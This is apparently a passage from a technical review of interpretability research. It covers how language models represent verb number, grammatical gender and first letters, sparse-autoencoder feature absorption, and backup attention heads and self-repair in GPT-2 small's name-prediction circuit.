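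Outside language, the results are mixed. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) edited an image classifier's activations to indicate whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary probe and 54% with a dropout probe. In a simulated road junction, they edited the activations of a car that couldn't see the other one. Dropout rates from 0 (an ordinary probe) to 0.8 worked equally well, and 0.9 was worse. The two-halves test had found redundancy in the cars' activations too, so an ordinary probe can work even when that test is positive.

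Other methods also leave open how much models use syntax to answer questions. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences like "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled. They looked for the features that most affected Gemma 2's next-word predictions, and separately for those that most affected its answers to questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The two sets shared 0% of their features for one type of sentence and 0.2% for another. Changing the syntactic features barely affected the answers, although the model got 71% to 83% of them right. Hanna and Mueller chose features by their effect on the model's output, so this result can't be due to a probe learning the wrong copy. They could still have missed features that had backups, because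 they scored each feature separately.

Syntax may also have component redundancy. GPT-2 has four attention heads that tend to attend from a verb back to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) gave the model openings such as "The flower by the bed is" and forced all four heads to attend only to "bed". They scored the model's preference for "blooming" over "made" on a scale where 1 is its preference when the sentence mentions only the flower and 0 is its preference when the sentence mentions only the bed. The average score over such sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

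Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may exist elsewhere in the network, or that these heads mattered only earlier in training. On this measure, the four heads did not have a significantly larger effect than four heads chosen at random. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, their effect was significantly larger than that of the random heads.

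## Singular and plural verbs

To choose between "is" and "are", a language model has to identify which noun is the subject and whether it is singular or plural. This second property, called number, is a much narrower concept than a whole syntax tree. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, one direction holds most of the information about verb number, though by one measure a little under a quarter remains when that direction is removed.

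### Minimal pairs and distracting nouns

A test of verb number needs only the start of a sentence and two verb forms. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Changing "keys" to "key" makes a minimal pair and changes the correct verb to "is". An experimenter can fill the same template with many other nouns, and grammar determines the correct verb each time. Gender is harder to test this way, because changing "John" to "Jane" brings in a name with its own associations.

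In "The keys to the cabinet", the word "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that could mislead a model about the verb. It is included to detect models that take the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun. Such a model gets the verb right after "The keys to the cabinets" and wrong after "The keys to the cabinet".

Attractors can also affect the results of ablation experiments. If both nouns are plural, a model that has lost the subject's number might still choose "are" because of "cabinets", and the experimenter could mistake this for a backup copy of the subject's number. An attractor with the opposite number prevents this error.

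Number is still not a concept with a single use. It also decides between "himself" and "themselves", for example.

### Neurons that carry number

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly GPT-2 prefers the correct verb. For each sentence in a minimal pair, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, divide the probability of the correct verb form by the probability of the incorrect form. The score is the product of these two ratios, minus 1. If the correct form is 50 times as likely in both sentences, the score is 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499.

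Average scores ran from 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the model's size, when the verb came right after its subject. In 2020, Vig and colleagues had reported scores below 250 for gender bias. One would expect this difference, since training rewards a model for getting grammar right, while a sentence about a nurse has no correct pronoun. Phrases containing an attractor lowered the scores for number, and adverbs between subject and verb raised them, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

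To see which neurons were responsible, Finlayson and colleagues set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject's number were reversed. They then looked at the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest effects. When the verb came directly after the subject, these effects grew towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. Transformer-XL showed the same split, but XLNet, which is trained on scrambled word orders, seemed to use one mechanism throughout.

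In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons had smaller effects and were spread over more layers. That could be component redundancy, or many neurons might each contribute a necessary part. Changing one neuron at a time can't distinguish these two explanations. Timkey and Linzen's more recent test of attention heads left a similar question open.

GPT-2 also had a larger margin for the correct verb with plural subjects than with singular ones in every type of sentence. The plural may be its default, as "male" seemed to be in Gemma, so an ablation test needs singular subjects too.

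### Which noun the verb agrees with

A model can also choose the wrong verb by matching it to the wrong noun, even if it identifies each noun's number correctly. In "The skater the officers love … happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A model that treated the gap as part of the clause should be more likely to choose "are", to agree with "officers".

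*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad et al., 2021) tested this on BERT. It used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, where "loved" is both singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to pick up verb number.

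Their edit multiplies the size of the activations at the gap by four along all eight directions and gives them all the same sign. For example, if the activation along one direction is −0.5 and negative values mean "outside", the edit changes it to 2 to mark the gap as inside the clause, or to −2 to mark it as outside.

Before any edit, BERT gave the wrong verb 8% of the probability shared by "is" and "are". Marking the gap as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. Marking the gap as outside the clause lowered the share by at most 2 points, but it was already low. On the sentences BERT originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the share by up to 16 points.

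General damage is an unlikely explanation for the results, although multiplying activations by four could easily cause it. In the controls, the edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and edits along eight random directions had very little effect. Directions found with one kind of relative clause also worked on others, though less well.

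At every layer, probes could detect whether a word was inside a relative clause, but the edits had the expected effects only in the middle layers. An experimenter who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone might therefore have intervened at the wrong one. Eight directions would now be more than necessary, but Ravfogel and colleagues found that the number made little difference to their results.

### Swapping a single direction

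Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 grammatical contrasts to compare methods of finding a direction. Each test uses two sentences, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which differ in the subject but share the attractor. As in Roger's swaps between "her" and "his" sentences, the experimenters replace the first sentence's activations along one direction with those from the second. If a is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b and s are the two activations, then b becomes

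b + (s·a − b·a)a

The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the second sentence's verb over the first's. A score of 4.56 means the odds of "are" over "is" rose about 96-fold. For each method, the benchmark takes the score at the best word position in each layer and averages these scores over the layers.

The table compares three ways of finding the direction against replacing the whole activation, in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Like Roger's Causal Direction Extraction, distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction to make the swap succeed.

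| Contrast | Whole activation | Difference of means | Probe | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard/guards behind the managers: is/are | 4.56 | 3.44 | 4.16 | 4.93 |
| The guard/guards that hated the manager: is/are | 4.68 | 3.56 | 4.42 | 5.23 |
| The guard/guards that the customers hated: is/are | 5.55 | 4.31 | 6.16 | 5.82 |
| The farmer/farmers behind the actors embarrassed: himself/themselves | 4.49 | 2.00 | 3.03 | 4.03 |
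| John/Jane walked because: he/she | 3.81 | 1.37 | 3.58 | 4.18 |

For verb number, the difference-of-means direction produces 75% to 78% of the effect of replacing everything, and the probe direction produces at least 91%. For gender, the probe direction produces 94%, but the difference of means produces only 36%. So a single direction can switch either concept, though averaging is a less reliable way to find the one for gender. The directions worked less well on "himself" and "themselves", which also depend on the subject's number.

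These percentages can exceed 100%, so they are not shares of the information. Suppose singular subjects are at (−1, −1) and plural ones at (1, 1), and the later layers use only the first coordinate. Replacing the whole activation changes that coordinate by 2. A swap along (0.92, 0.38) measures the difference in both coordinates and applies most of it to the first, which changes by 2.4. The change is larger because the swap also includes the difference in the second coordinate, a copy that the later layers don't use.

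The difference of means can also perform well for a trivial reason. In the contrast between "No consultant …" and "The consultant …", it matches the whole-activation swap almost exactly. Every pair differs by the same two words, so the average difference contains nearly everything that separates the two sentences, whether or not it relates to negation. Number pairs use many different nouns, so the result for verbs is more informative.

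DAS can succeed even when there is no grammar to find. When Arora and colleagues replaced the correct answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", DAS could often still produce those words. Its average score over all the tasks was 9.95, but subtracting its score on the arbitrary words left only 2.48, compared with 3.79 for the probe and 2.85 for the difference of means.

### Measuring number through the model's own output

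A successful swap shows that a direction can control the verb, but the rest of the activation might still contain the number. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure this remaining information without training a probe. They define the concept by lists of paired verbs, such as "walks" and "walk". As the model generates text, they record the activations from which it computes each next word, and use them to estimate I(C; H), the mutual information between the activations H and the number C of the next verb.

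They then use LEACE to find one direction for number and split each activation into the part along that direction, H∥, and the rest, H⊥. If the direction is right, H⊥ should contain no information about number. But this test can fail even with the right direction, because number is correlated with other things.

Suppose a model produces only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Deleting the number direction leaves the choice of verb in H⊥, and the number can be read from the verb, so all 0.88 bits of information about number remain. An eraser could remove them only by also deleting the identity of the verb.

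Guerner and colleagues avoid this problem by combining H⊥ from one context with H∥ from another, chosen independently, and letting the model compute the next word from the result. In the example, "go" and "walk" would then both be singular 70% of the time, so knowing the verb no longer helps, and the test correctly shows that the direction held all the information.

Writing I_q for information measured with these shuffled combinations, the three main ratios are

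erasure = 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H)

encapsulation = I_q(C; H∥) / I(C; H)

reconstruction = (I_q(C; H∥) + I_q(C; H⊥)) / I(C; H)

Erasure is 1 if the rest of the activation contains no information about number. Encapsulation is 1 if the direction alone contains as much information about number as the whole activation. Reconstruction measures whether the information about number in the direction and in the rest adds up to the amount in the whole activation. Two further ratios concern information about the next word other than number. Containment is 1 if the direction contains none of it, and stability is 1 if the rest of the activation keeps all of it.

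The last three rows of the table are for a different kind of concept, whether a restaurant review is positive or negative about one aspect of the restaurant.

| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Reconstruction | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English verb number | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| English verb number | Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
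| French grammatical gender | French GPT-2 base | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ambiance | GPT-2 large | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Ambiance | Llama 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Noise | Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For verb number, 22% to 24% of the information remains outside the direction, and the direction alone provides only a little over half. These add up to about three quarters of the original, so the remaining quarter appears only when the model has both parts of the same activation. Deleting the direction does almost no other damage, because the rest of the activation keeps all the other information about the next word.

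A high erasure ratio alone is not enough. For ambiance in GPT-2 large, the erasure ratio is 0.84, the highest in the table, but the direction alone provides only 9% of the information. Erasure worked worst for ambiance and noise in Llama 2, where most of the information remained in the rest of the activation. Some reconstruction ratios are above 1, which is possible because the numerator comes from shuffled activations and the denominator from real ones.

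It is not clear what the leftover number information is. Correlations account for some of what an ordinary test would find, since the erasure ratio in GPT-2 large is 0.69 without shuffling and 0.78 with it. Guerner and colleagues say that the rest could be nonlinear, or that correlations could have skewed the direction LEACE chose. They also fitted the direction on Wikipedia sentences and tested it on text the models had generated, where LEACE's guarantee no longer holds. In an earlier draft, Guerner, Svete and colleagues used only single-token words and put erasure at only about 50% for number and 30% for French gender. The exact figures clearly depend on the set-up.

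The experimenters could still control the verb despite the leftover information. They replaced the part along the direction with the corresponding part from contexts where the next verb was, for example, plural. Both GPT-2 large and Llama 2 then preferred the chosen form almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. Roger had similarly found that reversing a gender direction in GPT-2 flipped the pronoun, although deleting the direction had little effect.

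Erasure mainly hurt accuracy on plural verbs, so the model falls back on the singular. This is the opposite of the default Finlayson and colleagues suggested for GPT-2. The shuffling may explain the difference, because the replacement values come from generated text, where plural verbs are less common than singular ones. The default can therefore depend on the ablation as well as the model, so it is safer to report results for singular and plural subjects separately.

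### Grammatical gender in French

French grammatical gender looks like a compromise between verb number and social gender. Every French noun is masculine or feminine, and adjectives have to match, as in "français" and "française". The grammar determines the right answer, as it does for verb number, and much of the vocabulary, such as the feminine word for a table, has little connection with stereotypes about people. But grammatical gender still overlaps with social gender in nouns and adjectives that describe people.

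Grammatical gender did worse than number in the experiment. Erasure was only 0.57, and deleting the direction did not make the model significantly less accurate at choosing between masculine and feminine adjectives. Trying to force one gender worked even less well.

However, the comparison changes the language and the model along with the concept. The French GPT-2 was smaller than GPT-2 large and had less training data, and Guerner and colleagues noticed that small English versions of GPT-2 also gave notably worse results for verb number. They attribute the failure to the model. A fairer test would compare number and gender in French on the same large model.

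### Features shared across languages and kinds of agreement

A model that handles many languages might store "plural" separately for each one, which would make grammatical number very redundant. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies in Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe on the middle layer and picked the 32 features that most influenced the probe.

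Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and the overlap was larger for concepts that many languages have, such as number. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. In Llama 3, ablating every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, and ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

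This is good evidence that the probes rely on shared features, but weaker evidence that the model has no separate copies for each language. Brinkmann and colleagues tested probes trained before the ablation, and a new probe trained afterward might have found other features to use, as happened in every round of INLP. Each probe also read the sum of the activations over a whole sentence, so it detected whether the sentence contained a plural rather than the number of the next verb. But the researchers also used the same features to change the model's translations, so the features affect more than the probes.

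An ablation aimed at one kind of agreement may also disturb others that share the same units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this overlap in large language models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out that causal studies have mostly compared whole word positions, so it is less certain how far the overlap extends to attention heads.

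Number and gender also overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues found that two grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. They attribute this to words that mark both, such as the French pronoun "il". English verbs mark number but never gender, so "is" and "are" are a cleaner pair to test than most forms in a French sentence.

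## The first letter of a word

A one-line program can label the first letter of any word without error, whereas labelling verb number by grammar leaves a few doubtful cases, such as "the committee is" or "the committee are". The first letter also has few associations, since words that begin with S have little else in common. Language models still have to represent it, because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, receives "short" as a single token, so it must have learned in training that this token begins with S.

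*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this concept to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Brinkmann and colleagues used to look for shared grammatical features. The features in an SAE are called latents, and each has a fixed direction and an activation that is zero on most inputs. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, so that they can read or ablate the concept through its latent.

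### A latent that misses "short"

The experimenters gave Gemma examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word and treated it as the ground truth about where the model represents that letter. They then looked for the matching latent in each SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. The SAEs they used had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, only one or two latents clearly resembled the probe.

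None of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector. Its F1 score is 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of tokens activating the latent that start with S) and recall (the share of tokens starting with S that activate it). But latent 6510 is inactive on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, is active instead.

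Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes about as much along the probe's direction.

To find out whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and ablated only what remained, and the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the small "starts with S" part of the "short" latent to name the letter, not the rest of it. They call it feature absorption when a specific latent takes over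 part of the job of a general one.

### Why training favours the gap

Training pushes an SAE to rebuild activations accurately while keeping either the number of active latents or their total activation small. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for "starts with S" and one for "is the word *short*". The word "sun" is at (1, 0) and "short" is at (1, 1). Two latents can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways.

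| Solution | Directions of the two latents | Activations on "sun" | Activations on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Training favors the absorbed solution because it needs one active latent for "short" instead of two. If a quarter of all inputs start with S and one in twenty is "short", the average total activation falls from 0.30 to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent absorbs more of the general one. Their proof assumes the absorbing latent's direction can grow longer, but many SAEs fix every direction at length 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty in those SAEs, because the total activation on "short" is √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2.

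They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with these frequencies. When the two features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly. When the second occurred only with the first, it learned the absorbed solution. When the second occurred with the first 95% of the time instead of always, the general latent was still active when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

In the two-coordinate example, the activations hold no redundant information about the first letter. A linear probe on the first coordinate is always right, and deleting that coordinate removes the letter from both words. Ablating the "starts with S" latent changes "sun" but leaves "short" unchanged. This happens because of how the SAE divides up the activation, but an experimenter who saw the model still spell "short" correctly might conclude that the model keeps a backup copy of the letter. Ablating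 the "short" latent as well would remove the letter, but it would also remove the word's identity, which is collateral damage.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its normal level. In the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though it may not be the only cause.

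### Splitting, and how common absorption is

Sometimes several latents divide a letter's tokens between them in a way that is easy to understand. In one SAE for layer 0, one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm if the experimenter notices it and ablates both latents. To detect it, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. Whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the split. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each.

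They counted absorption only on words where the probe was right but all of the letter's main latents were inactive. One other latent had to point at least slightly in the probe's direction, and its ablation effect had to exceed the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. This strict test misses words where two latents share the absorption or the main latent is weakly active. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because attention heads have by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating anything at the word itself has little effect.

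Even so, absorption turned up in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to be active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 on first letters in Gemma-2-2B. That rate is for an SAE of a common design, BatchTopK, with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token.

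### "Lily" and other names

The same gaps affect concepts that people care about more. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent in the 1,000-latent SAE no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. Ablating the "female" latent in the larger SAE would therefore leave the gender information for "Lily" in place, and the result would look much like the redundancy that commenters suspected in Roger's experiments on GPT-2.

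When a latent for "female" is inactive on some name, it is hard to tell whether the latent has failed or represents something slightly different, such as female pronouns and common nouns. There is no such ambiguity if a "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short". The exact labels made this failure visible, and they are a better reason for choosing this concept than any guarantee that an SAE will represent it cleanly.

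In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to predict whichever of two names appears only once. The activations at one attention head carry both that name and the repeated one, and ablating either changes the model's preference for the right name by about 0.5. But the best SAE had a recognisable latent for 85% of the names to be predicted, while no SAE had one for more than 10% of the repeated names.

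The vectors for the names to be predicted were slightly longer on average. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names, which is good evidence that the small difference in length was at least partly why the SAEs had missed those names. The researchers call this occlusion. An experimenter who relied on the latents to list what the head uses would have missed most of the repeated names, even though they mattered just as much to the output.

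The other problem concerns the order of the two names, which has only two possible values. The SAEs routinely divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no obvious common meaning. The latents were more alike across training runs and datasets than chance would predict, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain them. Makelov and colleagues add that the SAE may not have failed, since the sparsest description of the activations may not include the order of the names. But they could also edit the order using one vector for each value, which they obtained by averaging activations, and this simpler description is clearly more useful for ablation.

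Most of these experiments used the original SAE design. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, edited the sentences almost as well as the averages did, especially when the researchers could pick different latents for each edit. This helps somewhat with controlling the model, but less with finding one latent per concept.

### First letters as a benchmark

Researchers now routinely use the first-letter task to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of eight tests and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. It replaces the ablation step with a measurement along the probe's direction, which works at every layer, and also counts partial and shared absorption. If the main latents contribute 2 units along the probe's direction for some word and other latents contribute 6, the word's absorption score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

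The new score is more sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. With the published settings, it includes every latent's positive contribution, however small, and excludes negative ones. Suppose a word's activation extends 10 units along the probe's direction. The main latent supplies 9.9, and many unrelated latents supply contributions totaling +3 and −2.9. The score is then 3/12.9, or 0.23, even though the main latent supplies nearly all of the 10 units. This inflation should be greatest for SAEs with many active latents. Those SAEs still showed less absorption, so the finding that sparser SAEs absorb more is probably sound. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) draws the same conclusion from SAEBench results.

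When Karvonen and colleagues increased the size of their SAEs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, absorption scores got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. The results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma, followed different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that Pythia-160M represents spelling too weakly for the test to work. If they are right, exact labels are useful only when the model has also learned the concept well.

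Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE is the most successful of these fixes. During training, its first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. In the earlier example, suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. When the first group reconstructs "short" alone, the squared error is 2 if the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. That latent therefore learns to activate on "short", and the "short" latent only has to add (0, 1).

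| With about 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

This method reconstructs slightly less accurately and takes about 50% longer to train. Its advantage over other designs often disappears when more than 200 latents are active per token. First letters may also be a favourable case for it. Every English word has one, so a latent for a letter is useful often enough to end up in the first group. A general concept that comes up rarely might fall into the same group as its special cases, where nothing prevents absorption.

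Later designs still measure absorption on first letters, including *AbsTopK* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn the hierarchy of features directly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes absorption to the training objective, in which only reconstruction accuracy is directly connected to what the model does. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a second benchmark made of families of concepts, a sensible precaution now that so many designs have been compared on the same 26 letters.

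Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when absorption should occur, but they use "absorption" to mean a different failure, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single "fruit" direction. Let λ be the penalty for one active latent, k the number of specific concepts present at once, and α the size of the detail that distinguishes each concept from its family. Separate latents incur a total penalty of kλ. One shared latent incurs λ plus an error of kα², so its total is lower when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). On artificial data, the switch between the two occurred within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 settings tested. But a token is only one word at a time, so for first letters k is 1 and the shared latent never has the lower total. The formula therefore can't explain why latent 6510 is inactive on "short".

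## Predicting a name in GPT-2 small

When Gemma still spells "short" after an experimenter ablates the "starts with S" latent, the apparent backup copy is an artifact of the SAE. GPT-2 small has real backups for a task about as narrow as spelling. One test sentence opens with Mary and John going to the store and continues with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply this name, but the model still favours "Mary" over "John" by almost the same margin after researchers ablate all three.

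### The task and its circuit

Mary is the indirect object here, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a simple rule gives the answer, which is the name that appears only once. They filled 15 templates with names drawn at random from a list of 100. The right name is therefore independent of the place, the object and the wording, which leaves little for it to be entangled with. Makelov, Lange and Nanda later tested SAEs on sentences of this kind.

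The margin is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it counts an answer as wrong if any other word scores higher than the right name.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues took what one head sends directly to the output and replaced it with what the head sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. Only a few of the model's 144 heads changed the margin much. By tracing back from these, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, which follows three main steps:

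1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

If this account is right, GPT-2 small should make more mistakes when both names are repeated, and it does. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

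Even the second step has some redundancy. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues changed each signal separately by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Substituting an unrelated name lowered the margin from 3.55 to 2.45. Making the position signal indicate the other name lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16.

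The margin is roughly 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The value of t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. An experimenter who erased only the repeated name from these heads would see the model still answer correctly, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use that name.

### The backup heads

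Several groups in the circuit contain more than one head with the same function. To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. The margin fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the ablated model and found other heads now copying the right name. Rushing and Nanda describe this as the first discovery of self-repair, which researchers have since found well beyond this task.

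Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads backup name movers. The count depends on their threshold, an effect of at least 2% on the margin, which they admit is arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the name movers in the intact model, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups matter. They used a single sentence template and replaced outputs with zero. Their margin started at 2.57.

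| Heads ablated | Separate effects on the margin, added up | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The three name movers have a combined direct effect of 2.52, almost the whole margin, but a total effect of only 0.28. Ablating them together with the backups does 1.9 times the damage expected from ablating the eleven heads separately. Because of this component redundancy, an experimenter who ablated one head at a time would conclude that none of the eleven matters much.

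Roughly half of the compensation came from heads other than the eight backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of about 1.1. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of about 1.2. With all eleven name movers and backups ablated, about half of the margin remains, and the model still picks the right name in 71% of sentences.

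### Copy suppression

Some of that other compensation comes from heads that normally lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues had found two such heads, which attend to "Mary", and called them negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what these heads do in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. A copy-suppressing head detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. On web text, this behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the effect that one of the two heads, head 7 in layer 10, has on the model's output.

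In the names task, the word that these heads suppress is the correct one. After the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before the negative heads act, so they suppress it less. Suppose a negative head lowers the margin by 2 in the intact model and by 0.5 after the ablation. It has then made up 1.5 of the lost margin without supplying the name. McDougall and colleagues measured this change for every later head and found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

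When the name movers copy "Mary", backup heads attend to "Mary" less and negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, so the backup heads copy the name more strongly and the negative heads suppress it less. It is not clear what the backup heads respond to. Removing the most obvious candidate, the direction that raises the score of "Mary", from the signal that reaches them made little difference to most of them.

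An experimenter who wants to know whether a model has a second way of supplying the name should therefore count the backup heads but not the negative ones. Both kinds make an ablation look harmless, though, and the negative heads are important. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) reproduced the backup effect in GPT-2 small and tested three pairings between groups of heads. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions of new ablations' effects the most.

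Wang and colleagues guessed that training with dropout produces the backup heads, and Nanda also raised dropout as a possible cause of Roger's results on gender. Dropout can't be the whole cause of self-repair, since McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. It could still have produced the backup heads themselves.

### Searching for backups after an ablation

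Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that become important only when others are missing:

1. The experimenter chooses the main heads, here the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, the experimenter ablates one other head and records how the scores of all possible next tokens change.
3. The experimenter ablates the main heads, then ablates the same other head as well, and records the further change.
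4. The head's score is the size of the second change minus the size of the first.
5. After repeating this for every other head, the experimenter ranks them. Backups should come out near the top.

To measure the size of a change, let vᵢ be the change in token i's score and pᵢ the probability that the intact model gives that token. The size is the average over prompts of

Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

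The formula subtracts v̄ because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The experimenter doesn't need to know which name is right to use the formula.

A small example shows why the second round of ablation is needed. Let m be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are ablated, and let b be the activation of a backup head, normally 1. The output is m + (1 − m)b. Another head also has an activation of 1 but has no effect.

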